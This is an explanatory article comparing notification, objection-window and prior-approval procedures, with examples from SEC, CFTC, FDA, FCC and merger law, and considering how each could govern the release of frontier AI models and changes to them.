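# Notification or Prior Approval: How Regulators Could Oversee Releases and Changes of AI Models

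## What notification, objection windows and prior approval mean

Notification, objection windows and prior approval are three legal procedures for overseeing the release of a product, or a change to one already on sale. Under a notify-only rule, the firm tells the regulator and may act at once. Under an objection window, the firm gives notice, waits for a fixed time, and may go ahead if the regulator has not objected by then. Under prior approval, the firm may not act until the regulator approves. Regulators of drugs, telecommunications, mergers and securities use all three between them, and lawmakers are now deciding which should govern new AI models and later changes to them.

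The choice became a live dispute in June 2026, when President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order set up a voluntary review of the most capable models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials cleared a broad release. Two critiques, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), concluded that the country now had prior approval in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

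### Five questions that separate the procedures

| | Notify-only | Objection window | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The firm, by giving notice; nobody need act after that | The firm, by giving notice; then the regulator, if it wants to stop the release | The firm, by applying; then the regulator, or the release never happens |
| Must the firm wait? | No | Yes, for a fixed time | Yes, until there is a decision |
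| What does silence mean? | Nothing, since the firm may already have acted | Yes | No |
| Who carries the burden of proof? | The regulator, after release | The regulator, before the deadline | The firm |
| What can the regulator do afterwards? | Investigate, penalise, and order a halt if the law allows it | Usually the same | Enforce the conditions of the approval, or withdraw it |

The default on silence, which is what happens by law if the regulator does nothing, is the row to look at first. Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma (2020), in *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law*, distinguish two legal fictions. Under a negative fiction, an unanswered application counts as a refusal, which the applicant can then challenge, while under a positive fiction it counts as granted. They observe that no legal system uses only one of the two.

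The OECD's *Towards a roadmap for simplifying business licensing procedures* describes how France treats two months of official silence as approval of a simple building permit, but makes an exception for requests to transport explosives. Italy does not apply this rule to matters of the environment, public health or safety. Governments let silence count as approval where a mistake would do little harm, and much of the argument about AI models is over whether they meet that condition.

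A rule's title is a poor guide to what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. The Illinois Department of Natural Resources' *Permit Approval* rule for dams gives officials 90 days to approve or deny a complete application, and if they do neither, the application counts as approved. The rule therefore works as an objection window, even though the word "permit" suggests that a dam needs explicit approval. The window can close more than 90 days after an application is submitted, because the count starts only when the department has all the information it requires, and the applicant can agree in writing to a longer period. Pausing or restarting the time in ways like these is called stopping the clock.

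A prior-approval law may require the regulator to decide within six months, but missing that deadline does not give the firm approval by default. The firm then has grounds to complain and perhaps to sue.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, puts that burden on the firm, which may not sell a product (or in some cases even develop it) until the regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise proposes that developers make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Under prior approval, a reviewer who is still unsure after reading the evidence can withhold approval for that reason alone. An objection window may require just as much evidence from the firm,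 but an unsure reviewer must object before the deadline or the release goes ahead. The US drug law of 1938 mixed the two approaches: firms had to submit evidence of safety, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to refuse.

The last row of the table matters most for notify-only rules, because they give the regulator powers only after release. A suspension power, meaning authority to halt something that has already taken effect, is useful only if halting it can still prevent harm. In 1937, before the United States required any safety filing for drugs, a company shipped a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but more than 100 people had died by the time they finished. Cases like this are the best argument for checking products before release. The OECD's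 *Licensing and Permitting* recommends that governments require approval in advance only where rules applied afterwards cannot work and the potential harm is both significant and hard to undo.

### What an AI company releases, and why it keeps changing

The AI models at issue are programs that produce text, code or images and get their abilities from training on large amounts of data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights amount to a single computer file. *Certified Safe* points out that anyone who obtains this file is in much the same position as the company that spent a fortune training the model.

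A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its day. Because that level changes over time, the term is awkward to use in a statute, so some lawmakers use a fixed number instead. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer.

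Further training of that sort produces a fine-tune, which is a new version of the model with different weights. A company might make one so that the model writes better legal contracts or refuses more requests for help with weapons. A system prompt is standing text that the company places before whatever the user types, such as an instruction to act as a bank's assistant and give no investment advice. Editing it doesn't change the weights and can take minutes, but it may change the model's behaviour a good deal.

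SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. An article on AI licensing in Lawfare describes two common ways to deploy a model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or another program. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download and modify them. A power to suspend deployment is more effective when the model is on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off within minutes. Nobody can recall published weights once thousands of strangers have copied them, which makes them harder to withdraw than the poisoned medicine, which inspectors could collect.

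A drug changes slowly because it is a particular substance in a particular dose. If the manufacturer alters the molecule, it has a different drug, and even a small change to the recipe requires new batches and shipments while old stock remains on pharmacy shelves. An AI product that runs on a company's servers consists of model weights, a system prompt, filters that block certain requests, and connections to tools such as web search. The company can replace any of these overnight, and every user gets the new version with their next message.

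Companies also have strong commercial and safety reasons to keep making changes. Users constantly find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, and *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that many new ones appeared every month. A waiting period therefore delays repairs as well as risky changes. The burden also grows with the number of changes. A 30-day window delays a company by one month a year if it releases one model a year. If the same window applied to a system prompt that the company edits every week, the company would make 52 filings a year and have about four pending at any moment.

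### One filing under each procedure

Suppose a company called Larkspur has finished training a frontier model and wants to release it on 1 June. The regulator's reviewer needs about three weeks to read Larkspur's 200-page file of test results. The reviewer will find that Larkspur checked whether the model refuses to help with computer hacking, but ran the check only in English.

Under a notify-only rule, Larkspur sends the file in the morning and releases the model that afternoon. The reviewer finds the gap on 20 June, 19 days after the public release. The regulator can demand more tests, but to have the model withdrawn in the meantime, it needs a suspension power and grounds for using it. It would also have to argue for the withdrawal against a company that already has paying customers.

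Under a 30-day objection window, Larkspur files on 1 June and plans to release on 1 July. The reviewer finds the gap on the same day as before, but the regulator still has ten days to object, and no customer has the model yet. Larkspur runs the missing tests and releases the model a few weeks late.

Under prior approval, Larkspur has no release date to announce and must itself show that the model refuses in other languages, but an attentive regulator who finds a clear fault reaches nearly the same outcome under either procedure. Even when there is no fault, the only difference is the length of the wait.

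The procedures part company when nobody reads the file. Imagine that the reviewer spends all of June and July on a competitor's model.

Under the notify-only rule, nothing changes for Larkspur. The unread file is useful mainly as a record if something goes wrong later. With the objection window, the model goes on sale on 1 July with the same legal standing as if the regulator had reviewed the whole file and been satisfied. Outsiders cannot tell from the release alone whether that review took place. Under prior approval, the model is still on Larkspur's servers after 1 August. The company loses income, and customers who might have put the model to good use also lose out, including security teams hoping to find flaws in their own software.

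An overworked regulator thus exposes the public to an unexamined product under an objection window, and makes the firm bear the cost of delay under prior approval. Regulators have ways to avoid both results. A regulator about to miss the end of a window can declare the file incomplete, or ask Larkspur to withdraw it and file again. A regulator with a growing pile of applications for approval can start signing them after a glance. If the staff shortage is bad enough, each procedure starts to work like the other, so the text of a law is only a first guide to how its procedure will work.

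Larkspur's filing concerned a release, but a legislature can apply any of the three procedures at an earlier stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how rules for training runs could tighten gradually. Companies would first have to notify the government of planned runs. Later, they would also have to submit a risk assessment before starting a run, and eventually they might need approval for particular runs. *Certified Safe* would require permission before training and again before deployment. It includes the earlier check because a spy can steal the weights of a finished model before the company releases it.

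### Registration, firm licences, incident reports and liability

Registration puts a firm or a product on a list. The authority learns that the firm or product exists and who is responsible for it, but usually doesn't judge whether it is safe. If officials can refuse registration and the firm may not trade without it, registration is a form of prior approval.

The word "licensing" is more ambiguous, because people use it both for permission to sell one product and for permission to be in the business at all. The OECD applies the terms licence and permit to any formal approval before an activity begins, whether for a single building project or the continuing sale of alcohol. But a shop with an alcohol licence can stock a new beer without further approval, while a drug company needs a new approval for each new drug.

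Early debates about AI blurred this distinction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported "licensing requirements", and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers that maintained programmes for managing risk and testing models before deployment. *Certified Safe* cites both as signs of support for approving models, but acknowledges that some proposals in Congress were not strictly approval schemes. The senators' proposal looks closer to licensing the firm, because a developer with the right programmes could apparently release several models under one licence.

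Whom a law covers is a separate question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should apply to large AI developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. Such a law could require notice of each release, a waiting period, approval, or none of these.

Incident reporting requires developers to tell the regulator what has already gone wrong, whereas a notify-only rule covers what is coming onto the market. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty can arise months after a release, or with no release at all, as when someone steals unreleased weights and a person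 is hurt as a result.

Liability requires no filing or regulator. Someone who has been harmed sues the company and, in a negligence case, has to prove that it failed to take reasonable care. American AI developers already face some liability of this kind, which *Certified Safe* treats as one more cost a firm weighs when taking a risk. A company may delay a release because it fears a lawsuit, but liability gives no official the power to order a delay.

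## Notification without a waiting period

Under a notify-only rule, the firm does most of the checking itself. It compares its product with the legal requirements, files a description and whatever evidence the law demands, often certifies that the product complies, and starts selling. The regulator reads the filing afterwards and can ask questions, but agencies differ widely in what they can do about unsatisfactory answers. Some can halt a product with a short order, while others must build a case and can only ask the firm to stop in the meantime.

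Lawmakers mostly use the procedure for small matters, such as the minor manufacturing changes that drug companies report once a year, though several state AI transparency laws also rely on it. In the futures markets, it is also used for much more important matters.

### Exchange rules that take effect on filing

American stock exchanges write rules for their members and set their own fees, but they must file every change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Section 19(b)(3)(A) of the Securities Exchange Act, some changes, mainly to fees, take effect as soon as the exchange files them. Changes that an exchange designates as "non-controversial" can also take effect on filing, as in a Boston Stock Exchange filing that the SEC (2008) published. However, the exchange must normally wait another 30 days before putting a non-controversial change into operation, so fee changes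 are a clearer example of notification without a waiting period.

The SEC then has 60 days from the filing date to suspend the change if suspension appears necessary or appropriate in the public interest, to protect investors, or to further the purposes of the Act. It doesn't have to hold a hearing first or prove a violation.

NYSE National, a stock exchange, filed a fee for one of its market data feeds on 4 December 2019, and the fee rule took effect that day. The SEC had 60 days from the filing to suspend the rule, and three weeks passed before the notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 26 December. The notice drew two comment letters. The SEC (2020) suspended the rule on 31 January 2020, two days before the deadline.

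When the SEC suspends a fee change, it also opens proceedings to decide whether to approve it, where the exchange has to show that the change complies with the Act. Anything the exchange did under the rule before the suspension remains valid.

The SEC does use this power, usually in disputes about money. In May 2021, it suspended charges for connecting customers to other firms' data feeds, including $3,000 a month for one feed (Federal Register, 2021). A second order that September covered monthly fees of $1,250 and $1,750 for options data (Federal Register, 2021). The SEC has even suspended a regulatory fee that an exchange had proposed to lower. These examples don't show how often the SEC intervenes, but they suggest that Congress could accept notice alone for fees because an overcharge costs traders money and a single order can end it.

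### Futures contracts listed the next business day

Futures exchanges can launch new products this way. Until 2000, an exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for every new contract. A law passed that year replaced the requirement with self-certification. An exchange may now certify that a contract complies with the law and list it without CFTC review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. Exchanges can still apply for approval if they want certainty, but the CFTC observed in a 2024 rule release that they typically certify instead.

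The current regulation, the eCFR's *§ 40.2 Listing products for trading by certification*, requires an exchange's filing to reach the CFTC by the open of business on the business day before listing. An exchange that files before the opening on Monday can start trading on Tuesday. One day is far too little time for anyone to study a new product, so in practice the rule requires only notification.

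The exchange must file the contract's terms, the intended listing date, its certification, and an analysis, with supporting documents, of the product's compliance. It must also post a copy of the filing on its website at the same time, so competitors and state officials can read it. Since June 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Implements Technical Enhancements To Streamline Product Self-Certification Process* (2026), one set of documents can cover several closely related contracts.

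CFTC staff may demand more evidence at any time, but stopping a listing is much harder. The commission can stay a listing only while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or considers a petition to change the contract's terms. The commissioners can't delegate that decision to staff. They can also bring an enforcement action. Each requires a case against a particular exchange or contract, whereas the SEC can suspend a fee based on a judgment about the public interest.

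Event contracts typically pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a party winning the Senate. In 2010 Congress authorized the CFTC to prohibit those that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A 2011 regulation gives the CFTC 90 days to review such a contract and requires it to ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review, but the exchange may refuse.

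The CFTC has prohibited contracts under the special power only twice, in 2012 and 2023, according to its proposal to rewrite the regulation, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Prior approval may not have stopped many contracts either. The CFTC says that before 2000, when exchanges had to show that a contract served an economic purpose, it never refused one for failing to do so. The requirement may still have deterred exchanges from submitting doubtful contracts.

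### The fight over election and sports contracts

For a while the CFTC was able to handle controversial products under this arrangement. In 2012 it prohibited contracts on that year's elections, about three months after announcing a review. In December 2020 the exchange ErisX certified contracts on National Football League games, which it planned to offer only to traders with a commercial connection to the games, such as licensed sportsbooks. The CFTC opened a review eight days after it received the filing. ErisX withdrew the contracts one day before the 90-day review period ended, and a commissioner later disclosed that staff had already drafted an order prohibiting them.

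In June 2023 Kalshi, a prediction market, certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC asked it to suspend listing and in September prohibited the contracts, on the grounds that they involved gaming and activity illegal under state law, had little use for hedging, and could give people a reason to spread misinformation about elections. Kalshi sued. In September 2024 a federal judge ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity and set the prohibition aside, without deciding whether they were contrary to the public interest. The CFTC appealed, but dropped the case in May 2025, after the change of administration.

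Crypto.com's exchange certified contracts on championship games in December 2024, and Kalshi followed with its own sports contracts in January 2025. The CFTC opened a review of Crypto.com's contracts that month but did not prohibit them.

By 2026 the agency was defending the products. In February it withdrew a 2024 proposal to restrict event contracts, which its chairman, Michael Selig, called a "frolic into merit regulation" in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Withdraws Event Contracts Rule Proposal And Staff Sports Event Contracts Advisory*. It also withdrew a staff notice that, as Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* describes it, had warned exchanges of possible state action over sports contracts. States were trying to enforce their gambling laws against the same products, and by June the CFTC had sued nine of them, according to CBS News' *Some states want to regulate prediction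 markets. Should the feds let them?*

The courts have disagreed. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*, reported that the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi in April 2026. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the company twice, holding that its sports contracts were bets and not swaps, which are financial instruments that only the CFTC may regulate under federal law. By November, Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counted a 2–1 split among the circuits and three petitions before the Supreme Court. Utah had just charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, one day after the CFTC sued the state to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

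The dispute is partly about what the 2011 regulation meant. The Ninth Circuit read it as a ban on all contracts involving gaming. If that is correct, the exchanges' certifications were wrong from the start, and the CFTC could arguably have halted the listings by pursuing the exchanges for false certification. The CFTC reads the regulation as permission to review contracts one at a time, which makes every sports contract lawful until the commission finds otherwise.

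On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule that settles the point for the future. According to *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026), the rule allows most sports contracts but excludes those on player injuries, referees' decisions, fights and school sports, among others. It takes effect 60 days after publication. Kalshi's lawyer has told the Ninth Circuit that the rule makes the court's reading of the old regulation moot, and the company is preparing its own petition to the Supreme Court.

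The market grew while the legality of the contracts was still unsettled. Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets passed $25 billion in 2025. An analyst quoted by Sieroty put consumer volume at $30.8 billion in November 2026 alone, and sports contracts slightly outsold the country's online sportsbooks that month. A court that found the contracts unlawful now would be closing an industry rather than stopping a launch, as it would have been in January 2025.

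The CFTC had enough information, because it had the terms of each contract before anyone traded it. But it lacked a power to pause trading and a settled definition of gaming, and after 2025 it no longer wanted to intervene. Under prior approval, trading would have had to wait for the agency's decision. Commissioners who favoured the contracts would probably still have approved them, but they would have had to issue a decision with reasons. States and sports leagues could have challenged that decision directly, whereas US courts rarely review an agency's choice to do nothing.

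### Telecom operators that declare and start

The European Union uses notification without a waiting period in the telecommunications industry. Under the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, a company that wants to run a network or sell internet access generally needs no individual licence. It operates under a general authorisation, which is a set of conditions that the law lays down in advance for all companies. A member state may require the company to submit a notification, but the company can start as soon as it has done so, and the regulator may not make it wait for a decision.

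The form requires little more than the company's name and registration number, a contact, a short description of the service and an estimated starting date. If the company asks, the regulator has a week to confirm in writing that the company has filed. The confirmation helps the company negotiate with other operators, but it isn't a permission. Messaging services that don't use telephone numbers are exempt from filing. Radio frequencies and telephone numbers are scarce, so companies still need individual rights to use them.

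This comes close to pure record-keeping, with the notice giving officials a contact. It works because the operator's obligations don't depend on the notice. An operator that breaks the conditions faces fines and, for serious or repeated breaches, an order to stop. If a breach seriously threatens public safety, the regulator can impose urgent measures before finishing its investigation, initially for up to three months. This approach makes sense where regulators already know what a bad service looks like and can write the conditions beforehand, which is harder for a product whose dangers are still unclear.

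### Food ingredients that nobody has to report

American food law lets companies introduce some ingredients without notifying the regulator. A new food additive needs approval from the FDA, but an ingredient that qualified experts generally recognise as safe does not, and the manufacturer may decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies. It can notify the FDA and seek a letter stating that the agency has no questions, but this is voluntary. Companies have been able to put new ingredients on the market without informing the agency for nearly 70 years, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026).

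In 2022, hundreds of people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish, and its maker, Daily Harvest, traced the problem to an ingredient called tara flour. The FDA did not conclude until 2024 that tara flour failed to qualify as generally recognised as safe. An earlier notice might not have prevented the illnesses, but the agency would have had a safety file on the ingredient from the start.

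In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending the practice. The agency responded by proposing to make the voluntary notices compulsory, as Masterson (2026) reported in August 2026 in *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*. At an October webinar covered by Sherman (2026) in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, officials said the change would give the agency and the public better information about what enters the food supply, while qualifying ingredients would stay exempt from premarket approval. The FDA was still inviting comments.

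### Is notice without a veto only record-keeping?

Critics of notify-only rules can cite the CFTC's June 2026 proposal. In it, the CFTC acknowledged that contracts contrary to the public interest may trade while it reviews them, and called this the "inevitable result of the statutory structure". It expected some exchanges to suspend trading on request, but the statute does not require them to. If the CFTC later prohibits a contract, traders' positions are closed out.

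Defenders reply that notice informs the regulator, deters firms and speeds up later action. The food rules support the point about information, since the FDA can't monitor ingredients it has never heard of. There is also good evidence that notice speeds up action. The CFTC was able to open its ErisX review in eight days because the exchange had already submitted the contract's terms and its arguments for them.

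The duty to file is less convincing as a deterrent. ErisX gave up when a prohibition was imminent, so the threat of an order probably influenced it more than the duty to file. Kalshi went ahead with election contracts even though the CFTC had prohibited similar ones in 2012, then fought the agency in court and won. A company that expects to win in court and gain a large market by being early has little reason to hold back just because it must file a form. Some firms may have quietly dropped products they would have been embarrassed to certify, but nobody can count those products.

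The objection therefore applies to the CFTC's version of notice but largely not to the SEC's. An AI law that copied section 19(b)(3) would let a company release a model on the day it filed, and let the regulator suspend access within 60 days without first proving a violation. A law that copied rule 40.2 would give the regulator the same filing, but unless the regulator could bring a case against the company, it could only ask the company to withdraw the model.

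## Notification with an objection window

An objection window adds a compulsory wait to the notice, so the regulator can examine the product before anyone has bought it.

American law uses objection windows of 7 to 30 days for large mergers, first human trials of new drugs, telephone charges, transfers of telephone companies, and public offerings of securities. The rules differ in how the regulator can extend the window, and even more in what the firm gains when it expires. A merger that nobody challenges within 30 days can still be challenged in court years later, but a telephone company that hears nothing for 15 days can keep the money it then collects, even if the charge turns out to be unlawful.

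### Thirty days to challenge a merger

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then wait. The waiting period begins when the agencies have filings from both companies, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It normally lasts 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is offering shareholders cash for their shares. The agencies can end it early if neither intends to act.

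A company that can't supply all the required information may file what it has and explain the gaps, and the waiting period still starts. If the gaps are substantial, the agencies can usually get a federal court to extend the waiting period until the company fills them.

Before the 30 days are up, either agency can demand more documents, known as a second request. The companies must then answer it and wait up to 30 more days, so the length of the review depends heavily on how fast they produce the documents. Only a court can extend the time further. Companies that want to avoid a second request can withdraw and resubmit their notice, which gives the agencies another 30 days. The International Competition Network's *ICN Merger Notification and Procedures Template* (2021) refers companies to FTC guidance on withdrawing and refiling.

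To block a merger, either agency has to ask a court for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps the companies separate while the case continues. It must persuade the judge that the merger may well be illegal, for example because it could substantially lessen competition. If nobody sues in time, the companies can merge.

Suppose two supermarket chains file on 1 September. They could merge after the 30-day window closes on 1 October, but on 25 September the FTC sends a second request, and the chains don't finish answering it until 12 January. The FTC then has until 11 February to sue, more than five months after the chains filed.

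### Thirty days before a drug's first human trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA an application describing the drug and the planned trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2025), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can let the trial begin sooner. Until the application takes effect, nobody may give the drug to a human subject.

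A clinical hold is an order not to start a trial, or to suspend one under way. The FDA issues it without going to court. When the agency was settling the procedure in 1987, one commenter argued that a hold shouldn't take effect until the company had used up its appeals, unless people's safety or rights were at stake. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explained that reviewers had little time to decide, because a trial could begin 30 days after notice. If a hold had to wait for the appeals, the trial might be over before the order took effect.

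The FDA may impose a hold if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the application lacks the information needed to judge the risk. A reviewer who can't tell whether a dose is safe can therefore object without proving that it is dangerous.

A hold also means that the company can no longer proceed by default if the FDA stays silent. *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999) confirmed a rule that gives the FDA 30 days to answer once the company has sent a complete response. But if the agency misses that deadline, the trial still can't go ahead until the FDA tells the company that it has lifted the hold.

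For example, the FDA receives an application on 3 March, so the trial could begin on 2 April. On 28 March a reviewer finds that the animal studies don't support the starting dose, and the FDA imposes a hold. The company sends new data on 10 May. The FDA should answer by 9 June, but if it doesn't, the company still has to wait.

### Seven or fifteen days for telephone charges

Local telephone companies charge long-distance companies for connecting calls to their customers. They list these charges in a tariff, a schedule of prices and terms that they file with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Section 204(a)(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* lets them use a fast procedure in which a price cut takes effect 7 days after filing and an increase after 15, unless the FCC acts first.

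The FCC can open a hearing and suspend the charge for up to five months, giving its reasons in writing. At the hearing, the company has to prove that the charge is just and reasonable. If the FCC hasn't decided by the end of the suspension, the charge takes effect, but the FCC can order the company to keep a record of what it collects. The FCC can later make the company refund any unjustified part with interest.

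The FCC's *July 1, 2026 Annual Access Charge Tariff Filings* (2026) shows how little time an objection window can leave. A company that wanted to raise a charge on 1 July had to file on 16 June. Opponents had until 23 June to ask for a suspension, and the company could reply until noon on 29 June. For a cut, the company filed on 24 June, opponents had until noon on 29 June, and the reply was due by noon on 30 June. The FCC then had half a day to consider the reply before the new charge took effect.

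A February 2026 proposal from the FCC (2026) would phase out the remaining charges between carriers and end the tariffs for them.

### Automatic approval on day 31

A company needs the FCC's approval to take over a domestic telephone carrier. The FCC's *Implementation of Further Streamlining Measures for Domestic Section 214 Authorizations* (2002) kept that requirement but made approval automatic in simple cases. The carrier CenturyTel wanted smaller companies to be able to notify the FCC after closing a deal. The order rejected this because the FCC had a legal duty to decide whether each transfer served the public interest.

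Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extension of Lines, New Lines, and Discontinuance, Reduction, Outage and Impairment* (2020), the waiting period starts when the FCC publishes a notice of the companies' application. Before publishing it, FCC staff check that the application is complete and suitable for the fast procedure. The public then has 14 days to comment, and the applicants have another 7 to reply. On the 31st day after the notice, the companies may complete the transfer unless the FCC has told them otherwise.

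The fast procedure is mainly for deals that are unlikely to harm competition, such as those where the buyer provides no telecommunications services. Other deals can qualify case by case. Staff can remove an application from the procedure at any time, for instance if the applicants are slow to answer questions or the deal needs more analysis. The FCC then aims to decide within 180 days of the notice, but the companies have to wait for an actual decision.

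In 2026 Pilot Fiber applied to take over customers and network equipment from ExteNet, another carrier. The companies filed on 31 March and added information on 29 April. The FCC's *Domestic Section 214 Application Filed for the Acquisition of Certain Assets* (2026) accepted the application on 15 May, which began the official review period. The FCC granted it 31 days later, on 15 June, in its *Notice of Domestic Section 214 Application Granted* (2026). The companies had waited 76 days in all, 45 of them before the official period began.

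### Twenty days for a securities offering

A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the SEC that describes its business and finances. Section 8 of the Securities Act makes the statement effective on the twentieth day after filing, or earlier if the SEC agrees. The company can then complete its sales.

If the company amends the statement during the 20 days, the period starts again, unless the SEC consented to the amendment or ordered it. Companies normally use this rule to delay their own statements. They include a standing "delaying amendment" that postpones the effective date until the SEC is ready to declare the statement effective. The statement then no longer takes effect automatically if the SEC does nothing, so the window works much like prior approval.

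Without a delaying amendment, the SEC has ten days from filing to notify the company that its registration statement looks incomplete or inaccurate on its face, and must offer a hearing within ten days of that notice. It can then block the statement from taking effect until the company corrects it. The SEC can also issue a stop order at any time if it discovers that the statement contains false information or omits something important, again after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

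Say a company files a registration statement on 1 April without a delaying amendment. The SEC has until 11 April to notify the company of an obvious gap, and the statement would take effect on 21 April. On 15 April the company corrects its accounts without first getting the SEC's consent. The statement then counts as filed that day, and its effective date moves to 5 May.

### Who controls the clock

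| Window | What starts the clock | What happens if the file is incomplete | Who must show what | How the time can be extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger, 30 days | The agencies receive both companies' filings | The clock still starts if the companies explain the gaps | The agency must persuade a court to block the deal | A second request, then a court order; the companies can also refile |
| Drug trial, 30 days | The FDA receives the application | The FDA can impose a hold | The FDA must give a ground for the hold; the company must then resolve it | A hold lasts until the FDA lifts it |
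| Telephone charge, 7 or 15 days | The company files the tariff | The FCC can reject a tariff that gives no proper notice of its effective date | The company must justify the charge if there is a hearing | Suspension for up to five months |
| Carrier transfer, 30 days | FCC staff publish a notice accepting the application | Staff can delay the notice | The applicants must show that the deal serves the public interest | Staff can remove the application from the fast procedure |
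| Securities offering, 20 days | The company files the statement | The SEC can refuse to let it take effect | The SEC must identify an omission or inaccuracy | An amendment restarts the clock |

The FCC has the most control when it reviews carrier transfers, because its staff decide when the review period starts and can end the fast procedure for almost any reason. The merger agencies have less, because they need a court order to block a deal or to extend the waiting period after a second request.

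Objecting is also less work for the FCC than for the FTC. A telephone company has to defend a charge that the FCC suspends, whereas the FTC has to build and win a case against a merger it objects to. An agency with few staff can object to many more products if the companies have to defend them.

### When silence protects the firm

In a 1932 railway case, the Supreme Court distinguished between "legal" and "lawful" rates. A rate was legal once the company had filed it and it had taken effect, so customers had to pay it. It was lawful only if it was also reasonable. Customers could recover money they had paid under a legal but unreasonable rate. Williams (2002) explained in *ACS of Anchorage, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that they couldn't do so if the regulator had itself declared the rate lawful.

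Before the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a telephone charge that the FCC left alone was legal, but customers could still get refunds. The Act made such charges "deemed lawful" if the company had used the fast procedure. If the FCC does nothing, the company now has the same protection as if the agency had ruled in its favour. If the FCC later finds the charge unreasonable, it can change only future prices.

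ACS, the local telephone company in Anchorage, benefited from this rule. The FCC had capped its return on interstate services at 11.65%, but found that it had earned at least 26.66% over 1997 and 1998. The agency ordered ACS to pay a customer about $2.7 million plus interest. The court held that ACS owed no damages for 1998, because the FCC had let that year's tariffs take effect without suspending or investigating them.

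The protection applies even to a charge that breaks the FCC's own rules. Those rules required Wide Voice, a small carrier, to cut certain charges to $0.0007 a minute in 2017 and to zero in 2018, but its tariff set charges of up to almost four cents. The FCC declared the tariff void from the start. In *Wide Voice, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Rawlinson, 2021), the Ninth Circuit agreed that the tariff broke the rules but held that the FCC could act against it only for the future.

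If a company overcharges its customers by $100,000 a month and the FCC finds out after ten months, the company keeps the $1 million. If the FCC had suspended the charge before it took effect and ordered the company to keep records, it could have made the company refund what it collected after the suspension ended.

Under the U.S. Code, by contrast, an agency that does not act during a merger's waiting period can still challenge the merger later. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the purchase, and lost at trial in 2025. But by the time an agency sues, the companies may have combined their staff and products, and a court will hesitate to separate them.

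A regulator's silence gives companies little protection in drug trials and securities offerings either. The FDA can halt a trial already under way. Under the U.S. Code's *Securities Act of 1933* (1934), a company faces civil liability for a false registration statement even if the statement has taken effect. The Act also makes it illegal to tell investors that an effective statement means the SEC has checked its accuracy or approved the investment.

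The carrier transfer rule falls between these positions. On day 31 the companies have approval, and the FCC publishes a finding that the deal serves the public interest. Opponents then have a limited time to ask the agency to reconsider or to challenge the approval in court. If nobody does, the FCC closes the case.

Congress could reasonably let a regulator's silence protect telephone companies' charges, because the worst result is that some customers pay too much. That rule would be a poor model for products that can injure people. If a law simply let an AI company release a model "unless the regulator objects," the company might also argue later that the lack of an objection meant the model was legal, while the regulator would say it determined only when the model could be released. Lawmakers can avoid that dispute by copying the sentence in the merger law that preserves the right to bring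 a case later.

### What the regulator needs before the deadline

An objection window does little good unless the regulator has a complete file, enough time and staff to read it, and legal grounds to object.

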